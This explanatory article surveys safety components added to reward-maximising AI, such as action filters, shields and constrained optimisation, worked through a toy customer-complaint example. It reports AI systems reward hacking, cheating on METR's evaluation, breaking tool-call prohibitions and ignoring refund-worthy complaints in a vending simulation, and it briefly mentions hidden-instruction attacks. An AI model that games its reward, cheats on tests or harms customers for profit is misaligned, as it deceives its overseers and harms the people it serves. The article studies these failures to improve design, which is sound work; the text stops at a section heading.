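# AI designs that combine reward maximisation with added safety components

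## Reward maximisers and the places where a safety component can be added

A reward maximiser predicts how much reward each possible action will bring and takes the action with the highest prediction. The reward is a number that the designers choose, such as points in a game, a company's profit, or the share of automatic tests that a piece of code passes. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions, aims to produce such systems. Developers now apply it to large language models as well as to robots and game-playing programs.

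Designers rarely manage to put everything they care about into one number. A company that rewards an automated agent for profit also wants it to obey the law and treat customers decently, but an agent that maximises profit alone will do these things only when they increase profit. Many researchers therefore keep the maximiser and add a safety component, meaning any part meant to improve alignment, the fit between what the system does and what people want from it. Their proposals include filters on actions, limits on harm, extra reward terms, deliberately altered world models, ties to a trusted policy, shortened planning horizons, fixed guardrail costs and separate predictors with a veto.

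### The parts of a pure reward maximiser

Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, gives such designs a name and a simple way to draw them. He defines a cognitive process as everything that happens inside an entity between perceiving the world and starting an action, and a cognitive architecture as the set of connected building blocks that make up that process. These definitions cover people, companies, governments and AI systems. A firm's sales and legal departments, for example, are parts of its cognitive architecture, and one can ask which part has the power to stop a profitable action. One can ask the same question about a machine.

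Holtman's simplest diagram depicts a pure reward maximiser, an architecture with no purpose besides reward. It runs through the same steps for every decision:

1. The system observes the context in which it has to act.
2. It draws up a list of all the actions open to it.
3. A predictive model estimates what would follow from each action.
4. The system scores each action on its predicted reward, using a metric that the system's owner has chosen.
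5. It picks an action with the highest score and performs it.

A pure reward maximiser has no step that checks whether an action is lawful or honest. Lawfulness and honesty can affect its choice only by changing the predicted reward, which is why Holtman compares it to a company that cares only about profits.

A reinforcement learner adds memory and learning to this loop. It takes one action per time step, and at the end of each step, software called the reward function outputs a number. A learning algorithm then uses past observations, actions and rewards to build a world model, which predicts what follows from an action. Designers don't have to write the world model by hand, which Holtman sees as much of the method's commercial appeal. Because the model is learned, it can also include patterns the designers never thought about, such as how likely a particular customer is to make trouble.

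### States, policies and discounted reward

Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process. At time step *t* the world is in a state *s*, the system takes an action *a* and receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The letters are close to universal; Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a recent textbook, uses almost the same ones. The maximiser's aim is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted reward, which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define in the standard way:

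$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,R(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\,\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over all the ways events might unfold while the system follows π. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 3.5 to the sum. With γ = 0.5 it adds about 0.01, and with γ = 0 only the present step counts. In textbooks, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected discounted reward of taking action *a* now and following the policy afterwards. This is the score in Holtman's fourth step, but a real system can only estimate it, and the estimate is only as good as the system's world model.

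### A complaint and four possible replies

Holtman illustrates the danger with a company that uses a reinforcement learner to serve customers through a website and rewards it for profit. Customers who feel mistreated may complain to the market regulator, which may fine the company. Once the world model predicts those fines accurately, they count as just another business cost, and the system learns to provide correct but expensive service only to customers who are likely to complain to the regulator.

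Different designs can be tested on the same small numerical version of this story. A company's agent must answer a complaint by giving a full refund, giving a partial refund, stalling, or sending a misleading waiver that gets the customer to sign away a valid claim. Quiet customers seldom report anything to the regulator, but vocal customers often do. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The figures are invented and the units are arbitrary.

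| Action | Profit before fines | Expected fine, quiet customer | Expected fine, vocal customer | Net profit, quiet customer | Net profit, vocal customer | Harm to the customer | How often a human clerk does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 40% |
| Partial refund | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| Stalling | 9 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9% |
| Misleading waiver | 12 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 1% |

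The maximiser's reward is net profit. With a quiet customer, the waiver earns the most, at 10. With a vocal customer, the waiver earns only 3, and the partial refund is best at 5. The fines alone therefore explain why the quiet customer suffers harm of 9 and the vocal customer harm of 1 when both have the same complaint.

In the notation above, the state is the complaint together with the type of customer, and discounting has no effect because the case ends after one action. The clerk's percentages are also a policy, under which the clerk nearly always gives some refund and uses the waiver one time in a hundred. Harm has its own column because it is not part of the reward. Researchers use the term "cost" for a measured amount of harm that is kept separate from reward.

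People will disagree about what counts as harm. Holtman imagines one stakeholder who thinks it is always wrong to discriminate between customers in this way, and another who would accept it as long as even the worst treatment is within the range of normal business practice. Designers have to settle this dispute themselves, or at least take a position on it, before they can say what the safety component is for.

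A cruder form of this behaviour has appeared in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which AI models run a vending-machine business for a year and are scored on their final bank balance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with a mean balance of $11,182, a record at the time, while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. The account is second-hand, and ignoring complaints takes less calculation than sorting customers by their readiness to report. But in both cases, a capable system with no separate term for how it treats people is scored on money.

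### What strong optimisation does to an imperfect reward

Net profit in the table is a proxy reward, a number the system receives that only approximates what its designers want. A poor approximation can be good enough for a weak maximiser. Suppose the agent can offer a quiet customer only the two refunds. It chooses the partial refund, for a net profit of 5 and a harm of 1. If stalling is also available, the agent chooses it, and profit rises to 8 and harm to 6. If the waiver is available too, profit rises to 10 and harm to 9. Each time the agent searches a wider set of options, its reward increases and the customer ends up worse off.

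Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, generalises this observation. It is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues use the example of exams. Marks track knowledge reasonably well among ordinary students, but a student under enough pressure to score well may cheat, which raises the mark without increasing the student's knowledge.

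Karwowski and colleagues also tested how often optimising a proxy reward in reinforcement learning first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They generated small artificial worlds, including grids, branching trees and random networks of states. For each world they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward in varying proportions to create proxies that were closer to or further from the true reward. They then optimised policies for each proxy under increasing pressure, allowing less and less randomness in the choice of actions, and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell. That percentage applies to these artificial worlds and random rewards, and is not a failure rate for deployed systems. The experiments do show that the reversal can occur without any cunning by the system, when a simple algorithm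 optimises a proxy in a world of a few hundred states or fewer.

Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in space, and the points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in that space, and maximising it means moving as far in that direction as the solid allows. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, optimising the proxy almost always increases both at first. Then the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it. This new direction still increases the proxy but may reduce the true reward, in which case further optimisation reduces it more.

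Reward hacking, a broader term than Goodhart reversal, means scoring high on the proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend. Unlike in a Goodhart reversal, the true reward need not rise at first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces reward hacking to Goodhart's law and hypothesises that it is inevitable when a system optimises a compressed stand-in for what people want. "Inevitable" is a strong word given that most runs in the toy experiments showed no reversal. Still, designers cannot count on finding a safe proxy. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be safe from hacking, whatever the environment and the true reward.

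A recent evaluation shows how far a score can diverge from what it is meant to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR regards neither figure as a robust measurement. Because the score was an evaluation result and not a training reward, the result does not show where the model's habit of cheating came from. METR believes that prompts and the wording of task instructions also influence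 how often a model cheats.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides suggestive evidence linking reinforcement learning to exploiting shortcuts. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. Two of the models, both from DeepSeek, share an architecture and initial training but differ in their later training. The one trained mainly on example answers exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for the one trained through reinforcement learning. Thaman calls this comparison observational because the models' later training differed in more than the use of rewards, so the result doesn't isolate the cause.

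### Where a component can attach

Holtman's blocks also show where a safety component can be added. The earliest place is the list of actions, where a filter removes forbidden actions before the maximiser chooses, as in Holtman's own variant with a software compliance officer. Once the filter removes the waiver, the maximiser cannot choose it, even though it would have earned 12.

Designers can add a safety component to the objective. They can subtract a penalty for harm, rank avoiding harm above profit, or cap the expected harm and let the system maximise profit within that limit. The architecture proposed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun also takes this approach. Its planner counts fixed guardrail costs against a plan, along with the cost of failing at the task.

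The world model is a less obvious place to add a safety component. Holtman suggests editing it so that it is wrong on a point the designers choose, for instance by leaving out the regulator. The maximiser then plans for a world slightly different from the real one.

Other designs add something from outside the loop. One option is to limit how far the maximiser may depart from a base policy, which is a trusted policy such as an imitation of the human clerk. Since the clerk hardly ever uses the waiver, a tight enough limit keeps the agent from using it often. Another option is a guardrail, a separate component that estimates the risk of a proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high, leaving the agent's policy unchanged. The Scientist AI proposal uses an independent predictor as the guardrail.

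The last place to add a safety component is the horizon, the stretch of future that counts towards the score. Karwowski and colleagues report that making agents myopic, so that they give little weight to later rewards, reduced the severity of Goodhart effects in their toy worlds. A short horizon also rules out useful long-term plans, so designs that shorten it try to recover some foresight through approval, in which an overseer judges an action before seeing its results.

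### Components at decision time and components in training

Two systems with the same diagram can still differ in when the safety component operates. A decision-time component runs whenever the system acts. Examples are an action filter between the agent and the customer, and a guardrail that checks each reply before it goes out. A training-time component shapes the system while it learns and does not run afterwards. A penalty in the reward function is usually of this kind, because many deployed systems run a network with fixed weights and no longer compute any reward. Early stopping is also a training-time component. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that halts optimisation before the true reward can begin to fall, given a bound on how far the proxy reward is from the true reward.

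A company could apply some safety components, such as a cap on harm, either at every decision or only during training. The second option works only if the habits a model learns carry over to situations that the training did not cover. Thaman's benchmark gives some reason to worry that they won't. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more often on harder variants. Thaman interprets this to mean that later training suppresses shortcuts only while the model can still find an honest solution.

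Thaman also measured the effect of a fix outside the model. Closing some of the shortcuts in the test environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms) without lowering the task success rate. This result supports using controls that do not depend on what a network has learned, although the people who closed these shortcuts knew where they were.

Decision-time components have weaknesses of their own. They use computing power at every step, and an operator in a hurry can switch them off. They can also miss harmful actions, which the maximiser will choose if they score higher than everything else the filter allows. Suppose the filter recognises the waiver by its wording, and a reworded waiver still earns 10, more than any honest reply to a quiet customer. The maximiser will choose the reworded waiver because of its score, even if no part of the system aims to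 fool the filter.

### Diagrams and trained networks

In practice, the blocks are often not separate. In the caption to his diagram of a reinforcement learner, Holtman notes that many popular architectures merge or approximate them to save computation or memory. Learners that use policy gradient methods, for example, compute an estimate of the best next action without scoring each alternative. Holtman counts even this as a limited world model because it encodes how the world turns actions into rewards. That is a reasonable description of what the system does, but it doesn't give an engineer a separate component to edit.

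The complaint agent could easily be a system of this sort, with one large network that reads the customer's message and writes a reply. After training on profit, it might send waivers to quiet customers and partial refunds to vocal ones, as the table predicts, without representing an expected fine as a number anywhere. It may have learned only that a certain tone in a message goes with a certain kind of profitable reply. Its behaviour would then match the diagram even though its internal workings might look nothing like it.

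Safety designs differ in how much they depend on the network's internal structure. Engineers can build a filter or guardrail as separate software and test it on its own, whatever the network's structure. Removing the regulator from the world model requires a world model that someone can locate and change. Designers must either build the system with a distinct world model or find the relevant knowledge in a network, where it may be spread over millions of weights. A penalty applied during training needs no separate component, and so leaves nothing that an inspector could check.

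The same questions therefore apply to every design. Does it remove the harm to quiet customers, the unequal treatment, or some other failure? What must be true about the world model, the measure of harm, the overseer or the filter's rules for it to work? What is its performance cost, meaning the reward or usefulness that the safety component takes away? For example, moving a quiet customer from the waiver to the partial refund prevents 8 units of harm at a performance cost of 5 units of net profit. Has anyone tested the design with a proof under stated assumptions, in a toy world, or on a system as capable as the ones that companies now deploy?

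## Filtering out forbidden actions before the maximiser chooses

Companies that aim to obey the law as well as make a profit usually employ compliance officers, who block illegal proposals however profitable they would be. Holtman's law-abiding reward maximiser copies this arrangement in software. A checking program takes a description of a proposed action and its context, and outputs yes or no depending on whether the action is legal. The system checks every action on its list and deletes the illegal ones before the maximiser scores any. In Holtman's example of an advertising system, the system deletes gambling advertisements when the viewer is a minor, and the maximiser shows the most profitable of the rest.

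Unlike a penalty, a filter rules out an action however profitable it is. Suppose the complaint agent lost 3 points whenever it sent the misleading waiver. The waiver would then earn 7 from a quiet customer, less than the 8 from stalling, so the agent would stop sending it. But if a customer had a much larger claim, the waiver could still be worth the penalty. In *SARC*, a proposal for building regulatory duties into AI agents, Besanson (2026) argues more formally that finite penalties cannot in general replace hard constraints.

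Holtman suggests building the check as an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that draws conclusions from explicit rules. Programmers would ask the legal department which laws the agent might break and translate those laws into rules by hand. An auditor can then read the rules and trace how they led to a decision, which nobody can yet do with a deep neural network. Holtman also finds worst-case analysis easier with such older techniques.

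He has a political reason too. Machine learning researchers who hear a demand for law-abiding AI will probably propose a research project, such as a network that converts any body of law into rules automatically. Nobody has solved that problem in general, so action on the demand is delayed even though programmers could meet it now with some unglamorous work. Holtman describes filters of this general kind as already in routine use, but his paper contains no experiment, so it gives no figures for how often the design violates its rules or how much it reduces performance.

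### What the maximiser does with the remaining actions

The complaint example shows how well such a filter works. The table gives the agent's choice under three sets of rules, using the earlier invented figures.

| Forbidden actions | Choice for a quiet customer | Net profit | Harm | Choice for a vocal customer | Net profit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Misleading waiver | 10 | 9 | Partial refund | 5 | 1 |
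| Waiver | Stalling | 8 | 6 | Partial refund | 5 | 1 |
| Waiver and stalling | Partial refund | 5 | 1 | Partial refund | 5 | 1 |

Banning the waiver costs the company 2 points of profit per quiet customer and prevents 3 points of harm. The agent now stalls quiet customers, which is legal but still does them a lot of harm. It also still treats them worse than vocal customers with the same complaint, because its score still includes expected fines. Holtman acknowledges that a law-abiding design may partly suppress this kind of gaming, depending on how good the laws are.

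The result in the last row depends on the agent having only four actions, each with a clear name. A real agent writes free text, so the company can't remove "stalling" from its options without first deciding which messages count as stalling. Asking for a receipt, for example, may be a reasonable step in checking a claim or a way to wear the customer down. A precise rule, such as a 14-day limit for an answer, is easy to check, but the agent can still delay its answer until the fourteenth day. A vague rule against unreasonable delay covers more cases but needs a person or a model to interpret it. If the interpreter is a neural network, the company loses much of the auditability that led Holtman to prefer written rules.

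The maximiser will pick any reworded waiver that gets past the filter, so the filter's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it protects customers. If the agent can draft 1,000 wordings and the filter catches 99% of them, ten get through, and the agent needs only one to send a waiver to every quiet customer.

Besanson's simulation illustrates how much his design depends on accurate tests for forbidden actions. He compared the design with alternatives, including auditing after the fact and filtering outputs, on an invented procurement task using 50 random seeds. The agent committed no hard violations when the tests were exact. When Besanson added noise to the tests or made enforcement fail some of the time, violations appeared roughly in line with those errors. He presents this as a check on the mechanism and makes no claim about real purchasing departments. A maximiser that searches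 for forbidden actions the tests let through could commit more violations than random noise would suggest. Besanson warns that a test which misses a class of harmful actions leaves a system "auditable against the wrong specification".

### Shielding: checking what an action leads to

Some actions break no rule at the time but make a later breach unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) handle such cases by computing the filter, which they call a shield, in advance from a rule and a model of the environment.

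One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learning system opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing at first how energy use depends on the water level. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each new valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear.

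Building the shield takes five steps:

1. The designers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. **G** means "at every moment" and **X** means "at the next moment", so the rule for the level is **G**(0 < level < 100). The rule that a valve which has just closed must stay closed is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{close})\rightarrow(\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big)$$

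2. They write down roughly what the environment can do. For the tank, this is the range of possible flows. The energy use can stay out of the model because it has no bearing on safety.
3. A program combines the rule and the model into a game between the controller, which picks valve settings, and the environment, which picks the flows. The tank's game has 602 positions.
4. The program marks every position in which the controller has already broken the rule. It then adds any position from which an unlucky flow could leave the controller with nothing but marked positions to move to, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked positions form the winning region, *W*.
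5. In each position, the shield permits only the actions that keep the game inside *W*.

If *g* is the current position, *l* the latest observation and δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) the position that follows action *a*, the permitted set is

$$\text{Permitted}(g,l)=\{a:\delta(g,l,a)\in W\}$$

For the tank, the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. An opened valve must stay open for three seconds and may add 6 litres in that time, so opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 99, but opening it at 94 could bring it to the forbidden 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes before it may open again. A filter that checked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres. A second later the tank might hold 99, and the agent would then have to risk an overflow or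 break the valve rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. It can come before the learner's choice and limit it to a list of permitted actions, as Holtman's filter does, or come after the choice and replace any unsafe action. The replacement version also works with a finished system that was designed without a shield in mind, but the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

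They proved that a shield enforces its rule and blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could make that action lead to a violation. They ran four sets of experiments, all small by present standards. In two grid worlds, only the unshielded robots ended with negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the run. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every breach of two rules about when to surface, without changing the learner's performance. In the tank, learners with and without a shield found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it sooner.

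None of these shields noticeably reduced performance, perhaps because most of the unsafe actions were also bad for the score. In the complaint example, the forbidden action is the most profitable one, so obeying the rule must reduce profit.

The guarantee also depends on the model being accurate. If the inlet could deliver 3 litres a second, a valve opened at 93 litres might bring the tank to 102, and the shield would have permitted it. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into the game by counting any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the controller. Their shields also had good information. In *Seaquest*, the learner saw only the screen, but the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A company has no comparably direct way to check whether a customer has understood a waiver.

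The method covers safety specifications, which are rules whose breach always shows up within a finite time, such as "The agent never sends a waiver." It doesn't cover "The agent eventually pays every valid claim", because however long a customer has waited, the agent could still pay later. An agent could therefore stall forever, even under a perfect shield. Adding a deadline turns the duty into a rule that a shield can enforce, but an agent given fourteen days may still wait until the fourteenth to answer.

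### Allowing a small risk

The tank's shield guards against every possible flow, however unlikely. In many settings, a shield this strict would block nearly every action, because almost any action has a tiny chance of ending badly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) requires safety only with high probability. A program calculates the risk of each critical decision from a probabilistic model, and the shield uses those risks to restrict the learner. In tests on the arcade game *Pac-Man* and on simulated service robots, learning with the shield needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes.

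The usual way of filtering out risky actions doesn't keep total risk below a chosen limit, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. A common shield compares the risk after an action with the lowest risk the agent could have achieved from the same state, and blocks the action if the ratio is too large. With the setting at one half, an action may at most double the minimum risk. The shield makes this comparison separately in each state and does not count risks the agent has already taken. Heck and colleagues give a two-step case in which the shield permits each action, yet an agent that takes both exceeds an overall limit of 10%.

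They also proved that no shield can both keep total risk within the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room offers a safe action and one that leads to certain disaster, and the limit on total risk is 50%. An agent that would take the dangerous action in only one room has a total risk of exactly 50%, which is acceptable, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to end in disaster. The shield's decision depends only on the room the agent is in, not on what the agent would have done in the other. To keep total risk within the limit, it must therefore forbid the dangerous action in at least one room, which interferes with an acceptable agent that would take the action only there.

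Heck and colleagues therefore offer shields that give up some permissiveness. A pessimistic version assumes the worst about everything it cannot observe. This makes it safe, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a traditional absolute shield. Another version starts strict and gradually learns which histories leave room for more risk. It keeps the safety guarantee and permits considerably more actions, although it may need a large collection of histories.

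All this requires a model with correct probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities while the agent explores and recomputes the shield as the estimates improve. But the agent most needs protection early in exploration, when it has little data to estimate from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) does without a complete model by training a network to estimate the chance that a whole multi-step manoeuvre will finish safely. In a simulated city, its agents trained considerably more safely than agents with a step-by-step shield and performed equally well. But a learned estimate can be wrong in ways that a calculation from a correct model cannot, and the Scientist AI proposal, discussed later, has the same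 problem.

### Rules for language-model agents

No one has modelled customer service as a small set of possible states, so developers who want to filter a language model's actions mostly write rules about its tool calls, the structured requests through which it cancels a booking, changes a database or sends an email. *AgentSpec* (2025) sets out a typical format. Each rule has an event that triggers it, conditions on the user's request and the agent's history, and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, perform a fixed action instead, or tell the model about the violation and let it try again.

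Models break explicit rules often enough to make filtering worthwhile. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with customer records, includes 165 tasks with at least one forbidden action, forbidden argument or protected piece of data. Agents attempted each task 16 times, with no special filter under test, and broke at least one prohibition in 232 of the 2,640 attempts (8.8%). They completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%. In 644 attempts, an agent obeyed every prohibition but still failed the task, so a filter on forbidden actions would have had nothing to block.

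Blocking forbidden actions can raise the success rate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports this result on a test that scores the final state of a database. The filter consisted of small Python checks on the arguments of each tool call and on the current database. Without it, an agent could make a forbidden change without noticing and ruin the task beyond repair. The checks blocked such changes before they were made, raising both task success and compliance.

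*NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, shows that the effect of these checks depends on the kind of task. On simulated airline bookings, the checks made agents more reliable. The rate at which agents succeeded five times in a row was 67% of their single-attempt success rate, compared with 51% without the checks. Performance did not drop on tasks where the checks never intervened. On retail orders, the checks made agents slightly less reliable, which the researchers attribute to the order in which agents made changes rather than to wrongful blocking.

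The same system did far worse on parts of *AgentDojo*, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The filter reduced success on legitimate tasks there by up to 76 percentage points. In the affected areas, a legitimate request could have the same structure as an attack. The filter can check whether an airline ticket qualifies for cancellation, but a payment request may contain nothing that shows whether it reflects the wishes of the customer or a thief. The misleading waiver poses a similar problem, because whether it misleads depends on how a particular customer will understand it.

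Rules about single calls also miss harm that builds up over several. Five requests for a receipt in a row amount to stalling, even though one is harmless. *AutoSpec* (2026) learns readable rules from records of agents' behaviour, which avoids some of Holtman's hand-translation, but each rule is triggered by a single event. *VIGIL* (2026) checks the whole run so far, so its rules can require one step to come before another or limit how often something happens. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies rules about order while the model is still composing a tool call, and returns an error if the model cannot produce a compliant call within a fixed number of tries.

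A rule about the past would catch the fifth receipt request. It protects less well against traps like the one in the water tank, where the agent may have no permitted action left by the time a rule blocks one. A shield avoids the trap because it works backwards from future violations, but it needs a model that covers those violations. For an agent that writes to customers and changes databases, that model would have to predict how people respond.

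### Reasons in place of fixed rules

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues argue that nobody can write a complete set of rules in advance for a complicated job such as therapy. Their proposed architecture, GRACE, still separates permission from optimisation. A moral module works out which kinds of behaviour are permissible. A decision module, which can contain almost any existing agent, then picks the most useful action of a permitted kind, and a guard blocks any action that isn't permitted. The moral module reasons from default rules, which hold unless a stronger reason overrides them. A human adviser or committee corrects the module case by case.

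Jahn and colleagues work through the example of an imaginary AI therapist. It starts with two defaults, to protect private data and to follow a patient's explicit wishes, and the second takes priority. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. The only default that applies requires the therapist to protect his location, so it does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable danger, and the moral module adds a default to report such dangers, which outranks privacy. Later the patient sends the same message and asks the therapist not to intervene. The duty to report now conflicts with the duty to respect his wishes, and neither has priority over the other. The moral module passes both options on as permissible, and the decision module chooses between them.

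This last step matters for a reward maximiser because, if the decision module maximises profit, profit will settle every moral conflict that the adviser has not yet ranked. In the complaint example, the agent might have one reason to answer quickly and another to check a claim thoroughly. Without a ranking, it could delay its replies to quiet customers and justify the delay as thorough checking. The adviser could correct this only after noticing it, and it might not notice, because quiet customers seldom complain.

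The therapist is a thought experiment, and Jahn and colleagues have yet to measure how often GRACE prevents violations, how often it blocks acceptable actions or how much it reduces usefulness. They list this evaluation as future work and point to two proofs of concept. Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes an early prototype of the approach. Her simulated robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It must not push people into the river, and it should rescue anyone who falls in. A shield can enforce the prohibition, but the rescue is a task the robot has to learn, so Dargasz trains a separate network for it.

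In her first tests, the robot learned both duties from feedback and acted on them. The feedback came from a program standing in for a human judge, so the tests don't show how well the method works when people are inconsistent or disagree. Dargasz also considers a robot that has learned to rank rescue above the ban on pushing. Such a robot might push one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning, which she regards as arguably justified. Many people would disagree, and because the ranking is written down, they could find it and ask for a different one.

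## Maximising reward under a limit on expected harm

An action filter either permits an action or forbids it, but much of the harm a company does varies in degree. In the complaint example, a partial refund leaves the customer with a harm of 1, and few people would ban it for that reason. Designers can instead give the maximiser a budget for harm, so that it earns as much reward as it can while keeping the average harm it causes within the budget.

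### The constrained decision process

Researchers call this setting a constrained Markov decision process. It has the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary one, plus one or more cost functions, each with a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the standard definition. If *c*(*s*, *a*) is the cost of taking action *a* in state *s*, the expected cost of a policy is

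$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

With *J*<sub>R</sub> for the expected discounted reward and *d* for the budget, the task is

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Designers only have to say how much harm they will tolerate, not how much profit a unit of harm is worth. The formula discounts future harm as well as future reward, so an agent can stay within its limit by delaying harm.

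A limit on expected harm also means that the best policy often chooses at random. Expected harm, like expected reward, is a weighted sum of a policy's coordinates in Karwowski and colleagues' flat-faced solid, so the limit removes part of the solid with a flat cut. Policies at the solid's original corners always do the same thing in the same situation, but the best remaining policy often lies on the cut between two of those corners and mixes their behaviour at random.

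### A price on harm that adjusts itself

Most training methods turn the limit into a price. They subtract the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

This works because maximising *L* against an opponent who picks λ to minimise it gives the same answer as the original problem. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower *L* without limit by raising λ. Otherwise, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves *L* equal to the reward.

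In practice the algorithm reverses the order, finding the best policy for a given λ and then adjusting λ. With λ fixed, existing methods can solve the problem because it is ordinary reward maximisation with *r* − λ*c* as the reward. When the limit is on expected cost, the reversal does not change the optimal value under mild conditions. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that it may well change when the limit applies to every single case.

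The training loop has three steps, which the algorithm repeats:

1. It runs the current policy and measures the average cost.
2. It adjusts the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. It raises λ if the average cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under, but never below zero.

In symbols, with a step size α, the third step is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

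Suppose the company sets a harm budget of 3 for quiet customers. The agent's score for each action then depends on the penalty per unit of harm.

| Action | Net profit | Harm | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.625 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Partial refund | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.375 | 4 |
| Stalling | 8 | 6 | 8 | 4.25 | 2 |
| Misleading waiver | 10 | 9 | 10 | 4.375 | 1 |

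The agent sends the waiver when harm carries no penalty, and gives the partial refund when the penalty is 1 per unit of harm. The two options tie at a penalty of 0.625, because the waiver earns 5 more reward but does 8 more units of harm, and 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625. The agent never stalls, whatever the penalty.

Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and the step size is 0.05. The waiver's harm of 9 is 6 over budget, so the multiplier rises by 0.3 a round, to 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.9. At 0.9 the agent switches to the partial refund, whose harm is 2 under budget, so the multiplier falls by 0.1 a round. When it reaches 0.6, the agent chooses the waiver again. From then on, the agent spends one round on the waiver for every three on the partial refund.

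The best policy gives the partial refund 75% of the time and the waiver 25% of the time. Its expected harm is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3, and its expected profit is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.25. The multiplier of 0.625 is also the expected profit the company would gain from one more unit of harm budget.

In this toy loop, only the average over many rounds meets the budget. If the company stopped training at the wrong moment, it would deploy an agent that sent the waiver to every quiet customer. A neural network usually changes its behaviour more gradually, but its multiplier can still swing back and forth. Developers therefore need to check that the version they release meets the budget, not just the training average.

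### What an average allows

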